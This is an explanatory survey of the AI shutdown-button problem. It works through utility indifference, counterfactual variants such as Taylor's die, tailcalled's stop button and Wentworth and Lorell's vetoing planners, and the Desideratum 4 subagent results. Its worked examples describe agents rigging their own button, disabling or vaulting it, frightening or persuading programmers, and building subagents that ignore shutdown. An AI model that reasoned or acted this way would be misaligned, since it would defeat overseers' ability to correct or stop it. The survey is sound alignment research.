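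Suppose the factory agent can request an inspection, and that most past requests came on days when a machine was broken. If the request were after the bar, the agent would take its own request as a sign of a broken machine and expect less production. With the request after the semicolon, the agent considers a broken machine equally likely whether or not it asks. The formula puts the button after the bar, so the agent can take an unpressed button as a sign of a good day.

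The two choices are easy to confuse. *Forum digest corrigibility utility indifference and related control ideas* (2015), a summary of early online discussion, says the paper uses causal counterfactuals, the kind of reasoning that do(no press) denotes. The paper treats the action this way, but not the button.

### The coin and the lottery

In the paper's example, an agent is about to learn how a coin landed and whether its button has been pressed. U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent can watch, or it can first build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

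If the agent watches, nobody presses the button, and it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so it expects 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10 and therefore builds the arm.

The arm has no effect on the coin. The extra 5 comes from the correction term, which makes a press worth whatever the agent expects to get without one. With the arm in place, the agent expects 10 without a press, so a press after tails is also worth 10, even though the agent has lost the toss. This violates Desideratum 3, because U rewards the agent for causing a press.

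The same calculation violates Desideratum 2. Suppose someone has already built an arm that presses the button on heads. If the agent leaves the arm in place, the button goes unpressed only on tails, which is worth 0. If the agent removes the arm, it expects 5. U therefore rewards the agent for removing the arm.

This problem is more serious if programmers, rather than the arm, press the button. Because U_N may be wrong, an outcome that scores very well may alarm them. Suppose the factory agent might discover a solvent that doubles production but poisons the river, and the programmers would press the button if it made this discovery. Under U_N, the discovery is good news, like heads. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent in this position has an incentive to modify the programmers so that they no longer press the button in response to such news.

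Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote the paper, later described a version in which an agent that wants money buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that presses its button unless it wins the jackpot. If the ticket costs $2 and has a one in ten million chance of winning $1 million, the agent loses $1.90 on average. But if the agent conditions on the button not being pressed, it considers only the case in which it wins, and values the plan at $999,998. It therefore buys the ticket and is almost certain to be shut down. Yudkowsky called this an "infinite improbability drive", because the agent acts as if it could make any unlikely event happen by arranging for the button to be pressed if the event doesn't occur.

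The agent has to make these arrangements before it knows the result. Once it has seen the ticket lose, the ticket has lost whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent has nothing to gain from pressing. An evaluator who checks only whether the agent reaches for its button after bad luck, and not what it sets up beforehand, could therefore miss the problem. The paper points out that an agent that cannot reach its button might commit itself to doing damage whenever it is disappointed, so that the programmers press the button in those cases.

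### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues wrote that this behaviour resembles what evidential decision theory recommends. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow contrasts that theory with causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist picks the act expected to do the most good, while an evidential decision theorist picks the act that would be the best news about the world, even if another act would make the world better.

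The two usually agree, but not always. Suppose a hidden condition makes people more likely to book a medical scan, so that 30% of people who book one have the condition, compared with only 5% of those who don't. For someone who knows nothing else about their health, booking a scan would be evidence that they have the condition. Evidential decision theory can count this against booking, even though skipping the scan doesn't cure anyone and delays treatment for those who need it.

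The philosopher David Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news" in 1981. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but object to his example, Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has filled a box based on its prediction of your choice. They point out that some rival theories recommend the same choice there as evidential decision theory.

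The comparison with the U-agent is only partial. An ordinary evidential agent that maximized U_N would not build the arm, because building it is no evidence about the coin, and the agent would expect 5 either way. The U-agent builds the arm because it also conditions on no press, and the arm makes "no press" coincide with heads. The U-agent already treats its own action causally, so turning it into a causal decision theorist would not help, and its treatment of the button needs to change instead.

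### Three readings of Desideratum 5

The coin example can be extended to separate three ways of reading "maximize U_N", though the extension does not come from the paper. The programmers now press the button with probability 0.2, however the coin lands. Heads is still worth 10, but the agent loses this value if it shuts down. Building the arm subtracts 0.1 from the agent's utility. The agent can also disable the button, which subtracts 0.5. Both deductions apply whatever happens next.

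On one reading, the agent has accurate beliefs, so it uses the real chance of a press and takes into account that a press will shut it down. On a second, it conditions on no press. On a third, it uses do(no press), calculating as if neither the programmers nor the arm could press the button.

| Reading | Watch | Build the arm | Disable the button | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 | 4.0 − 0.1 = 3.9 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | Disable |
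| Conditioning on no press | 5 | 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | Build the arm |
| do(no press) | 5 | 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | Watch |

If the agent has accurate beliefs, the arm's only effect is to lower its expected payoff by 0.1, because the arm presses the button only after tails, when there is no prize to lose. Disabling the button helps by removing the 20% chance of losing the prize. If the agent instead conditions on no press, the arm is worth almost twice as much as any other option. Under do(no press), the coin keeps its ordinary odds, so using the arm and disabling the button are both a waste of effort.

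An agent with accurate beliefs and no other restraint therefore violates Desideratum 2, while one that conditions on the button not being pressed violates Desideratum 3. An agent that uses do(no press) violates neither here, but it has other faults, as the title of *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* suggests.

A test with different numbers might not distinguish the readings. An agent with accurate beliefs disables the button only if the chance of a press is above 10%. At 5%, watching is worth 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, which is more than 4.5, so the agent behaves like one that uses do(no press). The agent that conditions is easier to detect, because it will give up anything up to 5 for the arm.

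It also matters that the programmers ignore the coin. If they instead press the button in 10% of heads cases and 30% of tails cases, the overall chance of a press is still 20%, but heads now makes up 0.45 / 0.80, or about 56%, of the cases without a press. An agent that uses do(no press) still values watching at 5, but one that conditions on no press values it at about 5.6, so conditioning makes the agent too optimistic even when it builds nothing.

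### The case for accurate beliefs

Accurate beliefs about the button help the agent plan, although they also give it a reason to disable the button. Suppose the factory agent can take a job that pays 7 by noon or one that pays 10 if it is still running at midnight, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will shut it down in the afternoon. With accurate beliefs, it expects 7 from the first job and 5 from the second, so it takes the first. Under either of the other readings, it takes the second because it calculates as if it will still be running at midnight. Programmers who expect to stop the agent that afternoon would presumably prefer that it take the first job.

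One way to keep this advantage is to let the earlier desiderata take precedence. If they rule out both disabling the button and building the arm, the agent with accurate beliefs watches the coin, which it values at 4.0. Nayebi takes this approach. His task utility scores the cases in which a human switches the agent off as well as those in which no one does, although his Desideratum 5 applies "in the absence of shutdown", which could suggest that the agent should consider only the cases without a press. In his theorem, the agent maximizes this utility subject to its other requirements, which include preserving the switch. The agent can therefore plan for a real chance of shutdown, but if the other requirements fail to rule out some way of interfering with a press, its task utility may reward it.

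Thornley requires the agent to pursue its goals "competently" but doesn't specify what chance of a button press it should assume. An agent that buys a lottery ticket because it has arranged to be shut down if it loses is hardly competent. But an agent that uses do(no press) might do most jobs well and go wrong only where a shutdown is likely, so the competence requirement doesn't settle whether the agent should use do(no press) or accurate beliefs about the button.

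### Other assumptions the agent could make

Commenters proposed two readings besides these three when Soares announced the paper on a forum, in So8res (2014), *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*. One of them, Karl, suggested that the agent should expect presses at their real rate but assume that it will go on maximizing U_N after a press. In the coin example this gives 5 for watching, 4.9 for the arm and 4.5 for disabling the button, the same values as do(no press). Holtman later used a similar agent as his standard for Desideratum 5.

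Karl's assumption differs from do(no press) if a press does anything besides shut the agent down. Suppose the button also sets off an alarm that sends the staff home, which would lower the agent's utility by 1 even if it kept working. If the chance of a press is 60%, Karl's agent values watching at 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.4 and disabling the button at 4.5, so it disables the button. An agent that uses do(no press) calculates as if the alarm will never sound, so it values watching at 5 and watches.

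Another commenter, lackofcheese, wanted the agent to assume a fixed chance of shutdown that its actions cannot change. The first version of this proposal added the average U_N over the cases without a press to the average U_S over the cases with one. Karl objected that this agent would manage the news, arranging a press when the task was going badly and preventing one when shutting down would go badly. Fixing the weights of the two averages does not prevent this if the agent can still choose which cases go into each.

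The revised proposal counts every case towards both averages. For each thing the agent might observe, it considers how well it could do by carrying on and by shutting down, and it gives these the same fixed weights whether or not the button has been pressed. Suppose the assumed chance of shutdown is 20% and shutting down always scores 0. Watching is then worth 0.8 × 5 = 4.0, building the arm 0.8 × 4.9 = 3.92, and disabling the button 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6, so the agent watches. Disabling the button no longer helps, because the agent still assumes a 20% chance of shutdown afterwards.

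However, this agent does not plan well for a real shutdown. In the two-job example, it compares 0.5 × 7 with 0.5 × 10 and takes the job that ends at midnight, because the 7 it could have earned by noon adds nothing to the shutdown half of its calculation. The programmers could change U_S to count that 7, but U_S would then have to include part of the goal that they do not trust.

### Tegmark's question

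The paper had examined one way of combining U_N and U_S. The physicist Max Tegmark asked Fallenstein whether one could prove that the same bad consequences follow from every U that makes an agent maximize U_N until the button is pressed and U_S afterwards, including combinations more complicated than adding a correction term.

Fallenstein replied that the answer is either trivial or underspecified. Fallenstein saw only one reasonable rule for the agent's second action, to maximize U_S if the button has been pressed and U_N otherwise. The agent knows by then whether the button has been pressed, so it has nothing to assume. The difficulty lies in the first action, which the agent has to choose before it knows.

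If "maximize U_N until a press" has the paper's definition, the general result is true but trivial, because that definition determines the agent's first action, apart from ties. Every U that meets the definition therefore leads the agent to build the arm and buy the lottery ticket.

If the phrase has another meaning, someone has to state it and defend it as a fair reading of the original demand. Fallenstein regarded this as a philosophical question that a theorem cannot settle. *Forum digest corrigibility utility indifference and related control ideas* therefore lists Tegmark's question as one that "isn't quite well-formed". Fallenstein also mentioned an alternative, Armstrong's original form of utility indifference, which avoids the lottery problem but has other undesirable consequences.

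Anyone who insists on the second row in the table of three readings has to accept the arm, but the mathematics doesn't require an evaluator to use that row.

### MIRI's account in 2025

The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells this history as a conversation with a computer scientist who keeps proposing ways to let a button switch an agent from one goal to another. The first proposal is the simple mixture of two utility functions. The second rescales the functions so that the agent expects equal utility from each, but the next setback makes the expectations unequal again.

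The last suggestion is described only as "some other clever idea". According to the companion, it means making the agent believe that nobody can ever press the button. The agent then terrifies its user after every setback so that the user presses the button. Since the agent believes that the button can't be pressed, it concludes that setbacks can't happen either.

This is the coin example with a frightened user in place of the arm. It describes an agent that conditions on no press, but not one that uses do(no press), which sees no connection between frightening the user and avoiding the setback. The claim is more careful in a footnote than in the main text, and there it covers only some of the proposed ideas.

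Readers raised a similar point when *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reposted the account on a forum. One had independently arrived at utility indifference with a known change that avoids managing the news, and wondered why the book still treated the switching problem as open. With this change, the compensation is calculated when the button is pressed, from the agent's actual situation. If the arm presses the button after tails, the agent has already lost the toss and is compensated for a prize of 0, so it gains nothing from the arm. The reader claimed only to have solved the narrow problem of switching goals without giving the agent a reason to control the button. Such an agent still has no reason to use any resources to preserve its ability to shut down.

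Another reader objected that *Corrigibility* considers only agents that maximize expected utility, and that the arguments for this restriction are weak. The failure of one formula for such agents is indeed limited evidence that the whole problem is hard. As further evidence of difficulty, the companion reports that mathematicians at workshops failed to find a really good idea, but it adds that the world has put little effort into looking.

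In the companion, MIRI's researchers say they wish they had called the shutdown problem something like the "preference-learning problem", because they wanted an agent that takes in one more yes-or-no answer from people about what it should prefer. This bears on Desideratum 5 as well, since on that view a press is an answer that the agent does not yet have. An agent that conditions on no press plans as though the answer were already known to be no. An agent with accurate beliefs that maximizes only U_N knows that the answer may be yes, but treats this as a risk to its present goal. The companion describes both kinds of failure, agents that remove the machinery for changing their preferences and agents that manipulate people into giving convenient answers, but offers no formula that avoids them.

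## Replacing the conditional probability with a counterfactual

The agent in the coin example builds its arm because it considers only the cases in which nobody presses the button, and the arm makes those the lucky cases. Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might remove this motive, but they did not work out a version. Others have since proposed several, most of which have the agent plan as though its actions could not affect some part of the world, such as the button or the programmers' wish to press it. This stops the agent from gaining by building the arm, but it creates new problems.

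Even specialists have confused such counterfactuals with conditioning. In *corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Armstrong at first wrote that causal counterfactuals allow the "infinite improbability drive" of the lottery example. He removed the remark after a reader replied that only the version with conditioning has this problem.

### A wire that sometimes fails

In Armstrong's original form of utility indifference, a press sends a signal down a wire, and there is a small chance that the signal fails to arrive. The agent switches to U_S only if someone presses the button and the signal arrives. Otherwise it goes on maximizing U_N. The correction term pays the agent what it would expect after a press whose signal failed:

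f(a1) = E[U_N | press, signal fails; a1] − E[U_S | press, signal arrives; a1].

The 2015 version uses the average over the cases with no press instead. Fallenstein showed that Armstrong's agent chooses its first action as if it were maximizing U_N with the probabilities

q(o; a1) = p(no press; a1) · p(o | no press; a1) + p(press; a1) · p(o | press, signal fails; a1).

These probabilities keep a button press as likely as it really is, but they exclude every case in which the signal arrives and shift the probability of those cases to the ones in which it fails.

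This removes the agent's motive for using the arm. With the arm in place, half the time the coin lands heads, nobody presses the button, and the agent gets 10. The other half of the time, the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button. The agent then imagines that the signal fails, but the coin has still landed tails, so it gets 0. Using the arm is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching.

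The repair depends on calculating the compensation from the right cases, as Armstrong explained to the researcher Jessica Taylor, who at first thought his version still allowed such schemes. In a simplified form of Taylor's example, an agent builds a machine that will receive between 1 and 10 units of steel, with each amount equally likely, and make one paperclip from each unit, for an average of 5.5. The agent could program the machine to press the button whenever it receives 5 units or fewer. The machine would then average 8 paperclips when it doesn't press the button, and the 2015 correction term would give a press the same value, making the whole plan worth 8. Armstrong's term values a press at what the machine would make if the signal failed after it received 5 units or fewer, which is 3 on average. The plan is therefore worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, so the agent gains nothing from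 it.

Armstrong's version also fills the gap that Holtman found in the 2015 formula. If the button is certain to be pressed, the 2015 formula has no cases without a press to average over. Armstrong's version can still average over the cases where the signal fails, because there is a small chance that it will.

The new fault is that the agent takes bad bets about the wire. Suppose the wire works 99% of the time, and a trader offers to pay the agent 10 if the wire is broken in return for 100 if it works. The true expected value is 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 100 = −98.9. If the agent is sure nobody will press the button, it calculates the same value and refuses. But if it presses the button itself, it counts only the cases in which the wire is broken, so it values the bet at +10. It therefore presses the button and takes the bet, and 99% of the time it loses 100 and shuts down.

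Soares and colleagues mentioned that Armstrong's version leads to bad gambles. In this example, his version also violates Desideratum 3, because U rewards the agent for pressing its own button. An agent that cannot reach the button still values the bet at 10r − 98.9(1 − r), where r is the probability it assigns to a press, so it takes the bet when r is above about 0.91.

All of this assumes that the agent cannot tamper with the wire. If it can, it may press the button in advance and arrange for the wire to break only when the coin lands heads. The coin has then landed heads in every case where the wire is broken, so the agent again expects 10. Fallenstein could see no such scheme for an agent that cannot influence the wire, but had not proved that none exists.

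### A die that holds or pushes the button

Taylor proposed a design that comes closer to do(no press). Someone rolls an unusual three-sided die. On one side, which comes up with a tiny probability ε, a hidden mechanism holds the button up however hard anyone pushes. On another, equally rare, the mechanism pushes the button down. On the third, which comes up almost every time, the button works normally. The agent's utility is

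w · U_N if the mechanism holds the button up,

(1 − w) · U_S if the mechanism pushes it down,

0 if the button works normally,

where w is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. Nothing in the world influences the die, so the agent in effect maximizes

w · E[U_N | do(no press)] + (1 − w) · E[U_S | do(press)].

In the cases that count toward the agent's calculation, the mechanism alone determines whether the button is pressed. An arm that presses the button after tails would make no difference in those cases, so the agent has no reason to build one. It does have a reason to prepare for shutdown, because its calculation gives U_S some weight from the start. Taylor expected such an agent to put off important decisions until it had seen whether the button was pressed.

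However, the agent now plans as if the programmers' actions had no effect on the button, and other people can exploit this. Soares found the same weakness in 2014, after using do() to rewrite a forum commenter's proposal. Suppose the programmers are certain to press the button. A stranger asks the agent for 1 unit now and promises 2 units in return if the programmers leave the button alone. The agent refuses, because it still expects them to press it. The stranger then promises the 2 units if the button registers no press. Because the agent plans with the button fixed as unpressed, it expects to receive the 2 units, so it hands over 1 unit and gets nothing back. Soares considered having the agent act as though nobody else could observe the button's state, but thought this would be very hard to set up.

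Taylor's other problem, which is worse, is that the agent can have an incentive to persuade the programmers not to stop it. When the mechanism holds the button up, programmers who push it will find that it doesn't work, and they may try to stop the agent by other means. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they will want to stop it, and that they will cut the power if the button jams, which reduces production from 10 to 0. With the button held up, the agent expects to produce 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it uses 1 unit to persuade the programmers that all is well, they never try to stop it and it expects to produce 9, so it persuades them.

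In reality, the button would almost certainly have stopped the agent, but the agent persuaded the programmers not to press it. This violates Desideratum 2, even though the agent gives no weight to whether its actions affect the button. Taylor, who credited Yudkowsky with noticing the problem, considered telling people never to use other means if the button fails, but thought this brittle and unrealistic.

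### Fixing the wish to press

One response is to intervene earlier in the chain of causes. *Stop button*, a 2021 forum post by a writer called tailcalled, fixes whether people try to press the button and leaves the button itself to work normally. Its utility function, in the notation used here, is

U = E[B | do(someone tries to press)] + E[U_N | do(nobody tries to press)].

B is 1 if the button goes down and the agent shuts down soon afterwards, and 0 otherwise. The agent always adds the two terms, whatever people want.

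Using a counterfactual deals with the power cut. The term that contains U_N assumes that nobody wants to stop the agent, so the agent gains nothing by reassuring the programmers. The term that contains B gives it a reason to keep the button within reach. Suppose production is worth 10, but falling boxes would hit an exposed button 5% of the time when nobody wants to press it. If the agent leaves the button in the open, it gets 1 from the B term and 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 from the U_N term, for a total of 10.5. If it locks the button away, it gets 0 from the B term, because people who tried to press the button would fail, and 10 from the U_N term, so it prefers to leave the button in the open.

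The result depends on the sizes of the two rewards. If production is worth 30, leaving the button in the open is worth 1 + 0.95 × 30 = 29.5 and locking it away is worth 30, so the agent locks it away. When a commenter raised a similar worry about mistaken shutdowns, tailcalled agreed that a designer would have to balance the two utilities.

*Stop button* also lists some side effects. Someone who tries to press the button may trip on the way, so the agent has a reason to watch people closely and press the button for them once it is sure they want it pressed. It also has a reason to keep people alive, since dead people cannot try to press the button, but this could mean keeping them alive in terrible conditions. The designer must also decide whose wish counts. If the agent may work only when nobody wants to stop it, one objector anywhere is enough to stop it, but if only people nearby count,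 it is unclear what should happen when nobody is nearby.

Soares replied with two scenarios. On Monday the task is going badly, and the agent considers frightening people into wanting to shut it down so that it can collect the reward. It decides against this because a wish it has caused does not count. On Tuesday the agent's actions horrify people, and they run for the button. Soares asked why the agent would let them press it, since it has caused this wish too.

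The formula does not reward locking the door. As tailcalled pointed out, setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. On Tuesday people are already trying to press the button, so the agent calculates the first term from the actual situation, and locking the door would reduce that term from 1 to 0. It would add little to the second term, which is calculated as if people had changed their minds. On Monday the agent cannot gain by frightening anyone, because each term sets what people want, regardless of what the agent does.

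Soares next objected to the post's suggestion of training the agent in simulations that force people either to want a shutdown or not to want one. He argued that an agent trained this way would believe it was always in one of these two kinds of world, and would benefit from finding out which. It could pick someone up and scare them. If they still didn't reach for the button, the agent would know that nobody ever would, and could stop keeping the button ready. So the agent would still have a reason to frighten people, because their reactions would give it information.

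After some revisions, Soares reached a version of the idea that he could not immediately break. In it, the agent believes that people's desire to shut it down rises and falls over time in a way that it cannot influence. The agent's utility is B if the desire ever passes a certain level, and U_N otherwise. Soares thought the idea had a good core but was not much closer to a satisfying solution, because the agent's belief is false. Someone could take its money by betting that people would want to shut it down as soon as it did something frightening. He also doubted that training in simulations would produce a lasting belief of this kind, since a capable agent would notice in the real world that people react to what it does.

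### Two planners with vetoes

John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed dividing the agent into two planners, which they call subagents. The planners are parts of one agent, not separate machines that it has built. The production planner maximizes E[U_N | do(no press)], and the shutdown planner maximizes E[U_S | do(press)]. The agent takes an action only if both planners approve it, and otherwise takes a default action chosen by its designers.

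The two planners fix the same variable as Taylor's die, but each can veto a plan, instead of their utilities being added together. Suppose the default action is worth 10 to the production planner and 40 to the shutdown planner, and a faster plan that would make shutdown impossible is worth 100 to the production planner and 0 to the shutdown planner. With equal weights, the faster plan has the higher total, 100 against 50, but the shutdown planner vetoes it because the default is better by its own utility.

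Wentworth and Lorell expect the planners to make a deal before anyone presses the button. The production planner is certain that the button won't be pressed, so it is willing to give the shutdown planner full control if it is. The shutdown planner is certain that the button will be pressed, so it is willing to give the production planner full control if it isn't. Once the button's state is known, the planner that was right takes over, so the agent shuts down if the button is pressed, as Desideratum 1 requires.

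They were less sure that the agent would leave the button alone, and a commenter argued that it would not. Suppose someone has entered the agent in a lottery, and a win would bring it many paperclips but make it harder to shut down. The commenter thought both planners would agree to keep the button unpressed after a win. The production planner would consider the win good and want it to count among the cases without a press, while the shutdown planner would consider it bad and want to keep it out of the cases with a press.

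This argument comes from the commenter's figures, which cover three equally likely cases. In the first, someone presses the button, and in the second, nobody does. Both planners score 0 in either case. In the third, the agent wins and gains control of the button, so the production planner scores 6 and the shutdown planner scores −6. The table adds the values under do(), assuming that the scores in each case do not depend on the button.

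| Planner and method | Leave the button unpressed after a win | Press it after a win |
|---|---|---|
| Production planner, conditioning on no press | (0 + 6) / 2 = 3 | 0 |
| Shutdown planner, conditioning on a press | 0 | (0 − 6) / 2 = −3 |
| Production planner, do(no press) | (0 + 0 + 6) / 3 = 2 | 2 |
| Shutdown planner, do(press) | (0 + 0 − 6) / 3 = −2 | −2 |

Both planners gain 3 by leaving the button unpressed after a win under conditioning, but they gain nothing under do(), because each planner counts all three cases whatever the agent does with the button. The objection depends on conditioning, which Wentworth and Lorell's design does not use. Wentworth pointed this out, and the commenter confirmed that they had assumed an ordinary conditional probability.

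A reader of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* asked whether MIRI's argument about an agent that terrifies its user after every setback refutes the design. It does not, because it also relies on conditioning.

The same commenter had a better objection to the version with do(). Both planners have staked all their influence on the state of the button, and neither believes that people affect it. But they care about reading it correctly, and people could cut its wires or stand in front of it. Both planners might therefore want the button in a guarded vault, surrounded by sensors and away from people. Nobody could then press it, even though the agent would not be trying to prevent a press. The agent might satisfy the no-intention reading of Desideratum 2, but it would fail the no-effect reading.

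The agent also makes bad bets, because it treats the button as independent of the people who push it. Wentworth suggested adding a third planner with accurate beliefs, which would trade with the other two and correct the agent's odds. He did not know whether this would bring back a motive to influence the button.

If the default action is to do nothing, the shutdown planner may prefer it to any useful work and veto everything else, so that the agent never pursues U_N. Wentworth and Lorell therefore need a U_S under which some useful plan scores at least as well as doing nothing.

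### Compensation at the moment of the press

Another option is to let the agent keep accurate beliefs and change only the time at which the compensation is calculated. The reader of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* who had reinvented utility indifference illustrated this with two people in London. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When someone presses it, a device works out how long each journey would take from where Bob is standing and adjusts his pay so that he expects to earn the same as before.

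Suppose it is 10 p.m., and Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral. Without a press, he will earn £100. If the button is pressed and he goes to the cathedral instead, he will earn £90, so the device adds £10. He therefore has no reason to cause or prevent a press. If traffic later delays him, the device takes that into account, so the delay gives him no reason to cause a press either.

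For an agent with a shutdown button, the correction term becomes

f(h) = E[U_N | h, carry on] − E[U_S | h, shut down],

where h is everything that has happened up to the press. In the 2015 formula, f depended only on the agent's first action. Here it also depends on how the coin landed.

If shutting down is worth 3 under U_S, the correction for a press after tails is 0 − 3 = −3, whereas the 2015 formula gives 10 − 3 = 7. The press is then worth 0, so building the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 before its cost, which is no more than watching is worth. In the three-step model, this method is the same as Karl's proposal.

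The calculation has to use whatever the press reveals. Suppose the arm can see the coin but the device that calculates the compensation cannot. If the device ignores the fact that the arm presses only after tails, it will give the agent 5 for a coin that has already landed tails. The arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, before subtracting what it takes to build, and the agent builds it.

Armstrong also pointed out that an agent can profit by distorting the estimates. If Bob could make the device estimate that the bridge was only 5 minutes away, it would add £25 instead of £10, and he would earn £115. Armstrong proved that this incentive disappears if the agent always expects its later estimates to equal its present one on average. A designer would have to ensure that this condition holds or prevent the agent from influencing the calculation.

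"Carry on" could also mean two different things. Suppose Bob has a bet that pays him £1 if nobody presses the button and costs him £1,000 if someone does. The device could estimate what he would earn by carrying on after the press, with the £1,000 already lost. He would then turn down the bet if a press was at all likely, but if he had already made it, he would have a strong reason to keep Alice from her button. Alternatively, the device could estimate what he would have earned if nobody had pressed the button, and refund the £1,000. He would then leave Alice alone, but he would accept the bet even if a press was almost certain.

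Changing the formula cannot remove this conflict. An agent that is indifferent to whether the button is pressed, no matter what else depends on the press, is also indifferent to losing a bet on it. The designer can limit the harm by keeping the agent away from such bets, but has to decide which fault is more acceptable.

### Which variable, when, and what the agent may learn

A designer who uses a counterfactual has to choose which variable to fix. The state of a button is easy to define, but an agent that ignores its own influence on the button may still have reasons to manipulate the people who press it. Fixing whether people want to press the button removes some of those reasons, but the agent's world model must then represent that desire, and somebody has to identify the representation correctly. It helps an evaluator to ask what else depends on the variable. The programmers who cut the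 power when the button jams and the stranger who bets on its state both cause trouble because they respond to something that the agent treats as having no causes.

The designer must also choose when the counterfactual applies. Taylor's agent and the two planners use it from the start, so they have a reason to keep shutdown possible before anyone asks for it. Bob's compensation applies only once someone has pressed the button, so before then he will not accept even a minute's delay to take a route that passes close to both the bridge and the cathedral. Using a counterfactual from the start becomes more complicated if someone may press the button at any time. Wentworth and Lorell would then add a shutdown planner for each moment at which the first press could come, and each planner would assume that it comes at that moment.

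The remaining choice is whether the agent may learn from events that tend to accompany a button press. *stop buttons and causal graphs*, a forum post that arrived at the causal version independently, points out that its agent ignores a hand moving towards the button and reacts only once the button goes down. If someone leaves the button on the floor, the agent will not avoid standing on it.

An example from the early discussions of these designs quantifies this loss. An agent sees a coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, someone presses a button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it is not, and anything else is worth 0. The best policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which yields 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 on average.

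An agent that fixes the button's position, and gives each position equal weight, treats the button and the coin as independent. It calculates that following the coin earns 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 2) = 1.25, while always making paperclips earns 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It therefore always makes paperclips and earns 1 unit less on average than the best policy.

With a shutdown button, the loss could be more serious than a misplaced paperclip. If the programmers are running towards the button, the agent has probably made a mistake, and it would be safer for it to stop at once than to carry on until they arrive. The person who gave the example therefore proposed a further desideratum, that the agent should respond to signs that a press is coming without trying to influence whether it comes. None of the 2015 desiderata requires this, since Desideratum 1 applies only after a press. Taylor knew of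 a design that could do it, but that design was not reflectively consistent, meaning that the agent would have reason to rewrite itself.

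## Do subagents and successors keep the shutdown behaviour, and at what cost?

On Desideratum 4, the 2015 paper proves only that an agent using utility indifference will not give up even a tiny amount of U_N to make its subagents obey shutdown commands. How the agent should behave instead depends on how we read the desideratum and how much production we would trade for obedience.

### Three readings

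Suppose the factory agent is about to build a crane. Desideratum 4 requires U to incentivize this "only insofar as" the crane also obeys shutdown commands, which could mean at least three things:

- **Restraint:** U gives the agent no reason to build a crane that ignores shutdown commands.
- **Provision:** U gives the agent a reason to make the crane obey, so it will accept some cost to do so.
- **Upkeep:** U also gives the agent a reason to keep the crane obedient, for example by replacing its radio receiver when it corrodes.

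The 2015 wording is closest to requiring restraint, in that U must not give the agent a reason to build subagents or successors that disobey shutdown commands. Arbital's *Corrigibility* accepts either an agent that is motivated to preserve corrigibility when it modifies itself or builds subagents, or one that has no preference for doing either. Nayebi replaces the condition on incentives with a flat rule that any subagents or successors must respect shutdown commands. An agent that mistakenly builds a crane that ignores shutdown commands breaks this rule, although U may have given it no reason to build one.

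Whether U restrains the agent depends on what we compare a disobedient crane with. Suppose a crane adds 20 units of production and costs the same with or without a receiver. U then gives the agent no reason to prefer a disobedient crane to an obedient one, but it does give a reason to prefer it to no crane. "Only insofar as" suggests the comparison with no crane, since the agent should gain nothing from a machine that does not obey.

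The literal wording covers only the construction of subagents and successors, not upkeep. Thorstad leaves the repair and preservation of safety measures out of his version of the problem. Holtman adds a sixth desideratum, that U must give the agent a reason to maintain the sensors and actuators it will need for a minimally successful shutdown. In his car factory example, "shutdown" means switching from petrol cars to electric ones. In one simulation, a fault will disable electric production at time step 10, and the agent can prevent this at step 3 by making one car fewer. An agent with a full correction term does not give up the car, so after the shutdown button is pressed it makes electric cars for three steps and then makes nothing.

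### Theorem 6

Soares and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that is starting a construction project and writing the software for all the heavy machinery. It can include a feature that halts the machines safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but this takes extra time. Suppose the project is worth 10 under U_N without the feature and 9.999 with it. If someone presses the button, U_S is −1,000,000 if the machines keep running and 0 if they stop.

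Write v_S(a1) for E[U_S | press; a1], the value of a first action under U_S if a press follows. Theorem 6 states that if

v_N(a) > v_N(b) and v_S(b) > v_S(a),

a U-agent prefers a to b, however small the advantage of a under U_N and however large its disadvantage under U_S. The correction term f = v_N − v_S explains why:

| Software | v_N | v_S | Correction f | Value after a press, v_S + f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
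| Ignores shutdown commands | 10 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,010 | 10 |
| Obeys shutdown commands | 9.999 | 0 | 9.999 | 9.999 |

The correction subtracts the agent's expected value of U_S, so when that value is −1,000,000, the correction adds 1,000,000. This fully offsets the damage, so the agent expects to be 0.001 better off with the disobedient software, even if someone presses the button.

The same reasoning applies when the agent acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own code. Arbital traces the fault to the minus sign in front of U_S and describes a dilemma for agents that act many times. If each version of the agent calculates its own correction, the current version disapproves of later ones because they use a different value. If the utility function already includes the later corrections, they increase to offset any damage to shutdown, and a self-modifying agent will not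 retain its shutdown function.

Theorem 6 describes an agent that will not give up utility to keep its shutdown behaviour, but a cruder design can give an agent a reason to remove that behaviour. Carey examined a naive version of utility indifference in which an agent that shuts down receives only the utility it expects once it has reached a state where people can stop it. If the agent expects more utility from avoiding that state, it may do so, or turn itself into an agent without a shutdown button.

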